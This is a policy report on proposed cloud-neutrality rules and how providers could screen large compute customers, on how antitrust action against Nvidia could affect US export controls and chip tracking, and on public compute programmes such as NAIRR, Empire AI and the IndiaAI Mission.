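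Two smaller provisions also complicate screening. A provider would have to publish its policies on denying service, which is fair to honest customers but also helps dishonest ones evade screening. If the published policy is to question anyone who rents more than 5,000 chips, some customers will rent 4,900 to avoid being questioned. The bill also lets providers use customers' private information only for "providing or improving" cloud services. Deciding whom to serve is arguably part of providing the service, but this should be explicit in the bill.

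Neutrality would make screening more reliable in one respect. Section 102 applies to a provider's affiliates and investments as well as to outsiders. A provider that demanded safety documents from a rival developer would also have to demand them from a developer it had invested in, so it could not use safety as an excuse to slow rivals.

### An anonymous buyer, a careless developer and a group of testers

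The table shows how an American cloud provider could treat three customers if Congress passed the model bill as written. The first is an unidentified foreign buyer that wants 2,000 chips through a reseller. The second is a well-known American startup that wants 30,000 chips for 96 days and has no plan for testing or securing its model. The third is a red-teaming group that wants 200 chips for a week. Such groups look for weaknesses in AI models by trying to make them do harmful things.

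| Customer | Can the provider question it? | Must the provider report it? | Can the provider refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous foreign buyer | Yes, section 203 would require this | No | Yes, while the buyer stays anonymous |
| Developer with no safety plan | Yes, if it asks similar customers the same questions | No | Unclear, unless another law requires a plan |
| Red-teaming group | Yes, on the same terms as others doing similar work | No | Only under a policy that it applies to others doing similar work |

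The bill would handle the anonymous buyer well only while the buyer remained anonymous. Once the buyer gave its name, the provider could rent it enough chips to train a frontier model without having to report anything. If the chips were in Singapore and the buyer worked for a Chinese company, the export rule would matter more than the bill, because 2,000 H100s are well above that rule's threshold.

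The developer with no safety plan is the hardest case. The provider could ask for a plan, but if the developer had none, the provider would have to either serve a risky customer or refuse and risk a lawsuit. It could also offer fewer chips until the developer produced a plan, but section 102 covers quality of service as well as access, so a court might treat this as discrimination too. A law requiring such developers to have a plan would solve most of the problem, because it would give the provider a legal reason to refuse.

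The red-teaming group would gain the most from neutrality. Its work looks like misuse, and a provider with a stake in a model developer might welcome that as an excuse to turn it away. Under section 102, the provider could not refuse this group while accepting another that does the same work without embarrassing anyone. It could still ban all such work, since the bill contains no general duty to serve. A better policy would ask each group to prove its identity and show that it has permission from the owner of any system it plans to attack.

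### Moving a half-trained model

Section 103 of the model bill would make it easier to leave a cloud or use several at once. A provider would have to transfer a customer's data to another provider on request, free and without undue delay. It would also have to make many of its most popular services work with those of other clouds. These rules would help honest customers, but they would also help a developer that trained for a month on each of three clouds to stay below a reporting threshold at each.

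Free transfers would hardly change that developer's costs. If its half-trained model takes up 10 terabytes and the provider charges 9 cents a gigabyte, moving it costs $900, compared with $208 million for the whole training run. Adapting the software to the next cloud is a bigger obstacle, which Ramzanali says can take weeks or months. Common interfaces would make this easier, but they would also make it normal to use several clouds. In his example, a life science company stores its work with Amazon, analyses it on Azure, trains models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs them on Google's cloud. If many companies did this, regulators could no longer treat the use of several clouds as a warning sign.

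Section 103 also makes no exception for suspended customers. A provider that cut off a developer for hiding a training run would still have to hand over the half-trained model promptly, and the developer could finish training it elsewhere. Banks can freeze money while authorities investigate, and a cloud provider would need a similar power to hold a model for a limited time.

Shared records could reveal a split run only if they contained quantities as well as verified names. With names alone, a regulator would see that one company had three cloud accounts, which is ordinary. Section 203 would require the names but remove the duty to report the quantities.

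The export rule has a similar weakness. Its threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked, for instance because they share workloads. Under the rule as Katten describes it, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and have 7,000 chips without reaching the threshold at any of them. Splitting the chips up this way would make it inconvenient to train one large model, but the company could still run many copies of a finished one.

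Portability could also help with records. Section 103 lets a customer take data the provider has generated about the customer's activity, which would presumably include usage logs. A new provider could ask a large customer for the logs from its previous clouds. The providers would not have to exchange information with each other, which would avoid some of the antitrust risk. A dishonest developer could withhold the logs from one of its clouds, so a regulator would still need its own records to catch the omission.

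### How banks, railways and power companies refuse customers

Companies in other industries have long had to serve customers while refusing some requests. Banks can generally choose their customers but must verify their identities. They can also ask about a suspicious payment and hold it while they investigate. Airlines must check passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations. An electricity company usually has to serve everyone in its area, but it doesn't have to connect a building with dangerous wiring. American railways have to carry chlorine and other hazardous chemicals on reasonable request if the shipper follows federal rules on packing and labelling.

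The railway is the best model for a neutral cloud. The government sets the safety conditions, and the railway serves any customer that meets them, including its competitors. Banks have more discretion, and they sometimes drop a whole category of customers because checking those customers costs more than they bring in. A cloud provider with the same discretion might refuse all small security research groups, since they spend little and take time to investigate.

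But the railway model depends on having rules to apply. Nobody can yet specify a safe training run as reliably as chemists can specify a safe tank for chlorine. Heim and colleagues list formal rules on access to large-scale compute among the work still to be done. Until those rules exist, a provider needs some discretion, even though it could abuse it.

Congress could allow this by adding a narrow safety exception to section 102. A provider could delay or limit service to a very large customer on grounds it had published in advance and applied to its own affiliates. It would have to notify a regulator at once, and the regulator would decide within, say, 14 days whether the provider must serve the customer. A provider that acted in good faith would not owe triple damages for that period. The provider could keep some details of its grounds confidential, disclosing the threshold for extra questions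 to the regulator but not to customers.

This exception would help both the public and the startup, which would get a quick decision from someone who doesn't compete with it. It would also expose the regulator to pressure both to approve and to refuse. A developer losing $2 million a day on idle staff would push hard for approval, while an official who approved a run that later caused a disaster would take the blame. The customer should therefore be able to appeal a refusal and apply again after fixing the problem. Heim and colleagues also want a process for appeals and corrective action.

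### Who should get the strongest cyber models?

Developers of models with strong hacking abilities have to make similar decisions about their own customers. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a criminal exploit them, and the request may look the same in both cases. Even people who want equal access to most models could therefore reasonably accept some screening for these.

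In 2026, the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of what the models could do, while OpenAI planned to cut off the coding tool Cursor because of who had bought it. OpenAI's later agreement with SpaceX set conditions on use instead of refusing access.

Section 102 covers clouds rather than models, so it would not apply to any of this. A neutrality duty for the leading model developers would apply, and it would need a safety exception even more than the cloud duty does. A cloud provider mostly knows how many chips a customer rents, while a model developer can see the customer's requests and so has better evidence of misuse. The developer is also more likely to compete with the customer, as OpenAI does with Cursor.

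Fair grounds for admission would include a verified identity, permission to test the systems, and secure storage for any flaws the customer finds. The size of the customer's contract and whether it sells a competing product would not be fair grounds. Small security companies and volunteer maintainers of open-source software would have good reason to object if a developer admitted only its largest clients, because they are responsible for repairing much of the software that attackers target.

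The November export rule leaves more of this to developers. It removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although the administration had already said it would not enforce the old rule. The government can still intervene case by case, as it did with Mythos and Fable. A domestic security company that is refused access can rely on little beyond its contract and ordinary antitrust law. An appeal to a regulator would help only if it were fast, because attackers may discover a flaw while the company waits three months for access.

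## Would antitrust action against Nvidia weaken control over AI chips?

The November 2026 export rule relies on chip suppliers to know where their chips go. Nvidia is the largest supplier and designs about five-eighths of the AI computing power that companies ship. US export officials need its help to keep advanced chips out of China, while US antitrust officials are investigating whether it has held back its competitors. If antitrust action strengthens those competitors, export officials could have to deal with more chip designers, some of them small and inexperienced. How much that would matter depends on the remedy, because most of what makes chips controllable is outside Nvidia.

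### How Nvidia could be harming competition

When chips are scarce, the seller decides who gets them. A cloud company that buys some processors from AMD might worry that its next Nvidia order will arrive late, even if nobody at Nvidia has threatened it. The US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia has put pressure on its customers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Such pressure would be hard to prove, because a shortage could also explain a late delivery.

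The department is also looking into tying, or making the sale of one product depend on the purchase of another. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 chips but can get only 600 unless it also buys Nvidia's network. If each extra chip earns $10,000 a year after costs, the other 400 are worth $4 million a year, so a rival offering an equally good network for $2 million less would still lose the sale. Nvidia could reply that its chips and network work better together, and a court would have to decide whether customers had a real choice.

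Software can have a similar effect. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is free, but programs written with it are meant for Nvidia's chips. A developer that switches to AMD has to adapt and retest its code, which may cost more than the developer saves on hardware. Offering good free software is ordinary competition. An antitrust problem arises if Nvidia uses licence terms or hidden interfaces to stop other companies from running CUDA programs on their chips.

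Finally, a dominant company can buy a rival before it grows, or buy something that rivals depend on. Groq, a startup that designs chips for running finished models, was a potential rival. Three other companies provide tools that users of any chip may need. Run:ai's software helps AI chips run more efficiently, SchedMD's open-source software helps run supercomputers, and Hugging Face hosts the main public hub for AI models. If Nvidia made each of these tools work slightly better with its own chips every year, its competitors would lose customers without Nvidia refusing to deal with anyone.

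### What the Justice Department is investigating

The conduct investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department had not announced a lawsuit, and the investigation may end without one.

| Subject | What Nvidia did | What officials are examining |
|---|---|---|
| Sales practices | Sold scarce chips to competing customers | Pressure on customers and tied allocations |
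| Run:ai | Bought the company | The purchase and Nvidia's conduct after it |
| SchedMD | Bought the company in December 2025 | The purchase, which worried specialists who rely on the software |
| Groq | Licensed its technology and hired its leaders in December 2025 | Whether the deal's structure avoided a merger review |
| Hugging Face | Agreed in 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion | Whether Nvidia could use the hub against rivals |

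Reports put the price of the Groq deal at $17 billion (Kitson, *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, 2026) or $20 billion (AiSeek, *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition*, 2026, an automated news summary).

Companies must report large mergers to the government in advance, but they can usually license technology and hire engineers without doing so. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains why this makes a case against Nvidia difficult. Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so the department would have to show that the deal worked like a merger even though control of Groq didn't change. Groq may no longer be able to compete as it did before, but a court can't easily send its former engineers back. Nvidia could face a fine, but the department is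 unlikely to force it to undo the deal. A successful case would therefore do more to discourage similar deals than to revive Groq.

The Hugging Face purchase is easier to stop because Nvidia doesn't expect to complete it until the first half of 2027. Officials have asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' chips and clouds. A court could make that promise a binding condition, but someone would then have to check whether Hugging Face was favouring Nvidia in subtler ways, such as by optimising popular models for Nvidia's chips first.

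Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later. The antitrust investigation was already years old when Reuters described it in October, so it did not result from his resignation, although NDTV Profit linked the two in its summary of a Semafor report. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang while his own Justice Department was investigating the company. Reuters found no indication that Trump had intervened in the investigation. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's dealings with it, according to The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*.

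### Cases in France, the European Union and China

French competition officials reportedly raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In June 2024 the French authority published a report on generative AI that warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In December 2024, however, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, one of the deals now under review in Washington. It found that customers would still have good alternatives that worked with Nvidia's chips.

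China's case concerned Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment that Nvidia bought in 2020. China approved the purchase on several conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. China's market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while US and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid. After Trump met President Xi Jinping that autumn, the White House said China would end its antitrust investigations of US chip companies.

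The timing strongly suggests that China was using the case as leverage in the trade dispute, whatever its legal merits. The case also shows how an antitrust remedy can conflict with export controls, because Nvidia could not keep supplying its best chips to Chinese customers on fair terms once US law prohibited the sales.

### What control over chips depends on

Control over AI chips has five main supports, and Nvidia is directly responsible for only the last:

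- **Export law.** The US government decides which chips need a licence, mainly by their performance. The same January 2026 rule covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.
- **Fabrication.** TSMC makes the chips of both Nvidia and its main US rivals.
- **Lithography machines.** TSMC depends in turn on ASML.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** Most AI processors need this fast memory close beside them. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it.
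- **Designers' cooperation.** Designers screen their customers, keep sales records, answer investigators' questions and can help track chips after a sale.

The first four would work much the same way if Nvidia had 20% of the market. They also limit what a designer can do. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that supply of manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory has not kept up with demand, so a new designer can't quickly sell large numbers of chips.

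The designers' cooperation matters most after a chip leaves the factory. TSMC may know that it made a chip for Nvidia, but it doesn't know which server maker bought the chip, which cloud company bought the server or who rents it.

### Export controls and chip tracking in December 2026

The US hasn't steadily tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China since they began in 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Sales of less advanced chips in China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October, but Nvidia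 has told investors not to expect any revenue from the country.

Congress may soon replace some of the administration's discretion with law. On 4 December Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
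- The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking equipment. The United States would first negotiate with its allies, then apply its own controls to foreign companies such as ASML.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

The length of the first ban is unclear. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, described a revised version that would make it permanent.

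One way to track a chip's location is to time its replies. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server in Singapore could send a request that only one chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. A chip in the same city could reply within a few milliseconds. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so the round trip to a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner could try to copy the key to a machine in Singapore, or could disconnect the chip, but inspectors could at least start by investigating chips that had stopped replying.

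Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits. The technology may have improved, but the announcement suggests that the earlier objections were partly commercial. Nvidia's requirement is narrower than the Chip Security Act because it covers one type of customer rather than every advanced chip sent abroad. It may miss smugglers who buy servers through a front company that doesn't present itself as a neocloud.

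### What each remedy would change

The table compares four possible remedies. It combines factories, lithography machines and memory in one column because antitrust action against Nvidia would affect them in similar ways.

| Remedy | Export law | Factories, machines and memory | Designers' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block purchases | No change | A surviving rival might use other suppliers | Little change |
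| Regulate sales conduct | No change | No change | Weaker if Nvidia has to serve customers it distrusts |
| Open CUDA to rival chips | Same rules, but China might need Nvidia less | No change | Little change |
| Sell stakes in customers | No change | No change | Fewer reasons to protect a customer, but less inside information |

Blocking the Hugging Face purchase would have almost no effect on control over chips, because the company distributes models and data rather than chips. Groq is slightly more complicated because its first chip stored data on the processor instead of in high-bandwidth memory, and GlobalFoundries, not TSMC, made it. If companies like Groq thrived independently, controls on memory and on TSMC's factories would cover less of the market. But Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology and now sells Groq processors, so stopping the deal would not have kept this kind of chip off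 the market.

Conduct rules could have a larger effect, depending on what they required. A ban on tying would limit how Nvidia sells its chips but not its choice of customers. A duty to supply all customers on equal terms could make Nvidia hesitate to cut off a suspicious buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation for possible chip diversion, on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. Under a strict duty to supply, Megaspeed could have argued during those 17 months that Nvidia had no legal reason to refuse it. To refuse such customers, Nvidia would need the same kind of safety exception as a neutral cloud provider.

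Opening CUDA is the remedy most likely to weaken controls on China. If programs written for Nvidia's chips ran easily on other chips, AMD would benefit, but so would Huawei. Chinese developers could switch away from Nvidia more easily, so losing access to its chips would hurt them less. A court could limit licences to companies that aren't under US sanctions, but it would struggle to keep a published technical specification from Huawei. The damage might still be modest, because the export controls already give Chinese developers a reason to rewrite their code for Huawei's chips.

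Making Nvidia sell its stakes in customers would probably help oversight. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia has backed cloud providers and AI companies and has guaranteed obligations connected to data centres that use its equipment. Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed $1 billion of a cloud company's debt, and the company's largest tenant is a prohibited Chinese buyer. Reporting the tenant could bankrupt the cloud company, and Nvidia would lose up to $1 billion as well as a customer. Without the guarantee, it would lose only the customer. As an investor, Nvidia may see contracts that an ordinary supplier would not, but a reporting rule could give officials the same information directly.

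### More designers and more factories

More competition in chip design would not necessarily mean more places that make advanced chips. If AMD, Google and Amazon took half of Nvidia's sales, TSMC would still make many of the wafers on the same ASML machines. A government that wanted to record advanced chips as they left the factory could still begin with one manufacturer. The total number of chips might also hardly change at first. If there is enough memory for 10 million processors a year, a new designer can take some of it from Nvidia, but total output can't rise unless the new chips need less memory.

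Over several years, chip designers might turn to Samsung or Intel to avoid waiting for TSMC, which would give officials a few more manufacturers to monitor. This would be manageable because both companies are based in the United States or an allied country and depend on much of the same equipment as TSMC.

Advanced factories in China would be a far greater problem for US controls, because a Chinese designer could then have its chips made at home. An antitrust remedy against Nvidia would not give China those factories. The Match Act targets the risk that China will get them, but it depends on companies whose commercial interests conflict with it. ASML, for example, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The bill's negotiators have already softened a ban on servicing some machines there to a requirement that companies get permission.

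### Lobbying for sales to China

Antitrust action could affect chip designers' cooperation more than any other part of chip control, so Nvidia's record matters. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given US companies the first chance to buy advanced chips bound for China. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who championed the bill, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill.

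A second large designer might not have supported it either. AMD joined Nvidia in lobbying against the chip provisions in this year's defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site.

Nvidia has a serious argument for selling to China. Shutting it out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* considers this the strongest argument against tighter controls. The concern is realistic, since Huawei was already close behind Nvidia in China in the first half of 2026. Lobbying against a rule is also different from breaking it. But Nvidia profits from a looser rule, so officials should be wary of relying on its advice about how strict to be.

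### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Supermicro was not charged and describes itself as a victim. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

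At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion worth of servers would contain 50,000 chips. Even at the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The alleged scheme began with a company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, so replacing Nvidia with several chip designers would not have blocked that route.

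The Megaspeed case raises more questions about Nvidia itself. Business Today's *US moves to blacklist Singapore AI firm at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that Alibaba was reportedly one of its largest customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping restricted chips reach Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the government has not announced charges against it.

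| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed, and Nvidia puts it on the "no sell" list |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel asks Commerce investigators about the case |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over |
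| November 2025 | Huang tells Bloomberg that Nvidia has found no diversion of its chips to China |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to its trade blacklist |

Most of these dates come from a government statement summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The New York Times first reported the general counsel's inquiry and found no evidence that Nvidia had influenced the outcome. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and request guidance, as other companies do.

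Some of this record favours Nvidia. It stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the government blacklisted Megaspeed, and prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. But Nvidia stopped the sales in the same month as the inspection, and the government's statement gives no reason for the decision. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang could not recall when he learned of the decision. If his account is accurate, Nvidia did not promptly tell its chief executive that it had stopped selling to a major customer under investigation, which is a serious weakness in a company the government relies on to prevent smuggling.

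Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. It also says that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and announces that Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticized Nvidia's controls after questioning its general counsel, comparing them to those of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

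Nvidia's dominance explains only part of this. Any chip designer earns money from an extra sale and bears little of the harm if the chip ends up with a foreign army, and a small designer may need the sale more. But dominance does give Nvidia unusual political influence, which could matter more than weak customer checks. The administration allowed H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang. It then approved 880,000 chips, including some from AMD, which is more than 17 times the 50,000 in the Supermicro estimate. Legal sales were therefore a larger potential route for advanced chips to reach China than smuggling.

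### Several designers, several compliance systems

Opponents of antitrust action can make a good case that one large chip designer is easier to supervise than several. When investigators wanted to know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, they could ask one company for records covering most of the market. With five designers, they would need to make five requests and work out whether buyers with different names were the same business. Nvidia can also afford a global compliance team, while a startup might have one employee who checks customers part-time.

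Smugglers could also look for whichever of the five designers has the weakest compliance system. Suppose each independently has a 10% chance of running a poor one. The chance that smugglers find an easy source is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if there is only one designer. The average share of chips exposed is 10% in both cases, because each of the five supplies only a fifth of the market, but smugglers who want 30,000 chips for one large training run need only one careless designer.

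A large theft would, however, be more noticeable at a smaller company. If the industry ships 10 million chips a year, 30,000 chips are 0.3% of a single designer's output but 1.5% of the output of a designer with a fifth of the market. A single designer's failure could also expose the whole supply at once. Whether one designer or several would allow better control depends on whether the government checks each designer's work or trusts it. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was asking about a market with one dominant designer, but inspections would be just as necessary with five.

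Competition could also eventually increase the number of chips. If lower prices led manufacturers to expand output from 10 million to 20 million chips a year, and smugglers still diverted 0.5% of them, the number diverted would rise from 50,000 to 100,000. Regulators would have to halve the diversion rate to keep the number constant. The same problem would arise if Nvidia expanded production on its own. Keeping a monopoly in order to limit supply would make chips more expensive for every honest customer, while a foreign government could pay the higher price.

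A common tracking standard would deal with much of the problem of having several compliance systems. The Chip Security Act would apply to advanced chips whoever designed them, so a new designer would have to meet the standard before exporting. Officials could publish technical requirements and let each designer meet them, with reports going to the government in the same format. They should not adopt Nvidia's software as the standard, because AMD's customers would then have to share information about their chips with AMD's largest competitor.

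It would be safest to have this standard in place before a remedy brings more designers into the market. That order is also more likely, because Congress could pass the defence bill within weeks, while an antitrust case against Nvidia would probably take years.

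## What public compute programmes have delivered so far

Public compute programmes get most of their chips from the same few companies that antimonopoly writers want to break up or regulate. The main US programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), mostly borrows its chips. It has supported hundreds of research teams since 2024, but its total capacity is probably too small to train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

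### From pilot to operations centre

NAIRR began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that runs it, kept the pilot going. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a company blog post from Granted (2026), describes the pilot as a federation of federal supercomputers, donated cloud credits, datasets and models.

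The pilot has grown quickly, though its number of private partners has hardly changed. In autumn 2025 it had connected more than 400 research teams and had 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects and had over 25 private partners, by NSF's count.

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the award is $35 million over five years, and the centre's tasks include building a single national portal, training users and coordinating the organisations that supply computing.

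The $35 million award covers operations but not research or buying infrastructure such as chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals. Even if NSF allowed the money to be spent on renting chips, $7 million a year would rent only about 270 at $3 per chip-hour.

A second NSF programme follows the same pattern. NSF will spend $100 million on coordination and training for up to ten regional computing hubs, while states, universities, companies and charities supply the machines. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that regional partners can pool more computing than any federal programme could provide alone. That is true under current budgets, but Congress could fund the purchase of more chips.

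The University of Utah already has a supercomputer, Redtail. KSL reports that the state, a family foundation, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia shared its $50 million cost. Researchers and students will use it first, and eventually businesses will too.

### The bill to make NAIRR permanent

No law requires NSF to keep NAIRR running, so a future administration could close it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worries that advanced research might otherwise happen only at large companies, out of public view.

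The Senate version, the CREATE AI Act, also has sponsors from both parties. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that the bill would give researchers structured access to AI models as well as computing, and would set up testbeds with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Structured access could let safety researchers study closed models, which public chips alone would not allow.

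Almost nobody in Congress seems to oppose NAIRR, but Obernolte may combine the bill with more controversial ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte's wider package would override some state AI laws for three years. None of the package's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress convenes on 3 January. If they fail, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills.

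Passing the bill would do more to protect NAIRR from closure than from underfunding. Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, so NAIRR could become permanent but stay small.

### New York, Britain, the European Union and India

Some other governments put more public money into computing hardware. New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities with its own computing cluster. The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers, the largest of which is Isambard-AI in Bristol. The EU has AI factories, supercomputing centres that also help researchers and companies use the computers, and it plans much larger "gigafactories" with private investors. India subsidises the use of privately owned chips.

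The budgets for the first three and the chip estimate for NAIRR come from California Compute, a site that campaigns for a public cloud in that state. NSF's September announcement gives no total for chips or computing power, so the NAIRR estimate remains unconfirmed. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Chips | Budget | Users | Access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | About 5,000 H100 equivalents | $35 million over five years for operations; partners supply most computing | About 900 research teams and educators so far | Monthly allocation cycle |
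| Empire AI (New York) | — | $400 million | Researchers at member universities | Through the consortium |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | £300 million | UK-based researchers | By application |
| AI factories and gigafactories (EU) | About 100,000 planned for each gigafactory | €7 billion for public supercomputing, 2021–2027 | Researchers and companies | Free for researchers at the AI factories |
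| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) | Startups, small businesses, researchers, universities and agencies | About ₹65 per chip-hour; extra review of large requests |

The budgets are hard to compare. India's covers seven areas of AI policy, and computing is only one of them, according to OECD records. NAIRR's leaves out donated computing and federal supercomputers funded from other budgets. The US Energy Department also gives researchers time on some of the world's fastest machines through a separate programme, so NAIRR is only part of American public compute.

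India's programme has the most chips of those already running, probably because a subsidy costs the government much less upfront than buying hardware. The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* quotes the programme's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, who hoped to reach 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. He also said the government would buy some chips for official work that has to stay on government machines.

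Indian experts disagree about who should get the chips. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh quotes Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research body at the Indian Institute of Science. Subbarao warns that serving requests in the order they arrive favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give startups more computing power only after they showed results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would instead concentrate the chips on a few deserving companies and research groups, because scale matters so much for frontier models.

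Of the two plans, only Balaji's could produce a competitor to the leading developers, but it would turn a programme meant to widen access into a subsidy for a few companies. Many Indian startups don't need that much computing because they adapt open models instead of training their own.

### National Compute's private grid

National Compute, a new US company, gathers computing capacity from cloud providers and AI laboratories and rents it to researchers, companies and agencies, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The company describes its business in terms that sound public, and a working document compares its "grid" to the electricity network and the interstate highways.

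National Compute is a private company financed by venture capital and institutional investors. Some of those investors are public universities and pension funds, but their investment doesn't give the public control over prices or access. National Compute would therefore fail the Public AI Network's test.

In October 2026 the company planned to give $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. At $3 per chip-hour, the credits would cover about 3,800 chips for a year, equal to three-quarters of NAIRR's estimated capacity.

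The donation was probably part of a much larger package. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports pledges from 11 companies, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The White House list has $100 million from a company called AMP and nothing under National Compute's name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. AMP's pledge may therefore be the same donation. The list gives no delivery period and doesn't explain how the companies valued their credits, so they could have overstated the amounts.

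National Compute aims to have 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and says partners have already allocated 750 megawatts. That could run up to 600,000 H100s, based on the power use given earlier for an H100 cluster and not counting power for cooling. But the allocated capacity may not be operating yet, and chips spread across many sites are much less useful for one large training run than the same number in one place.

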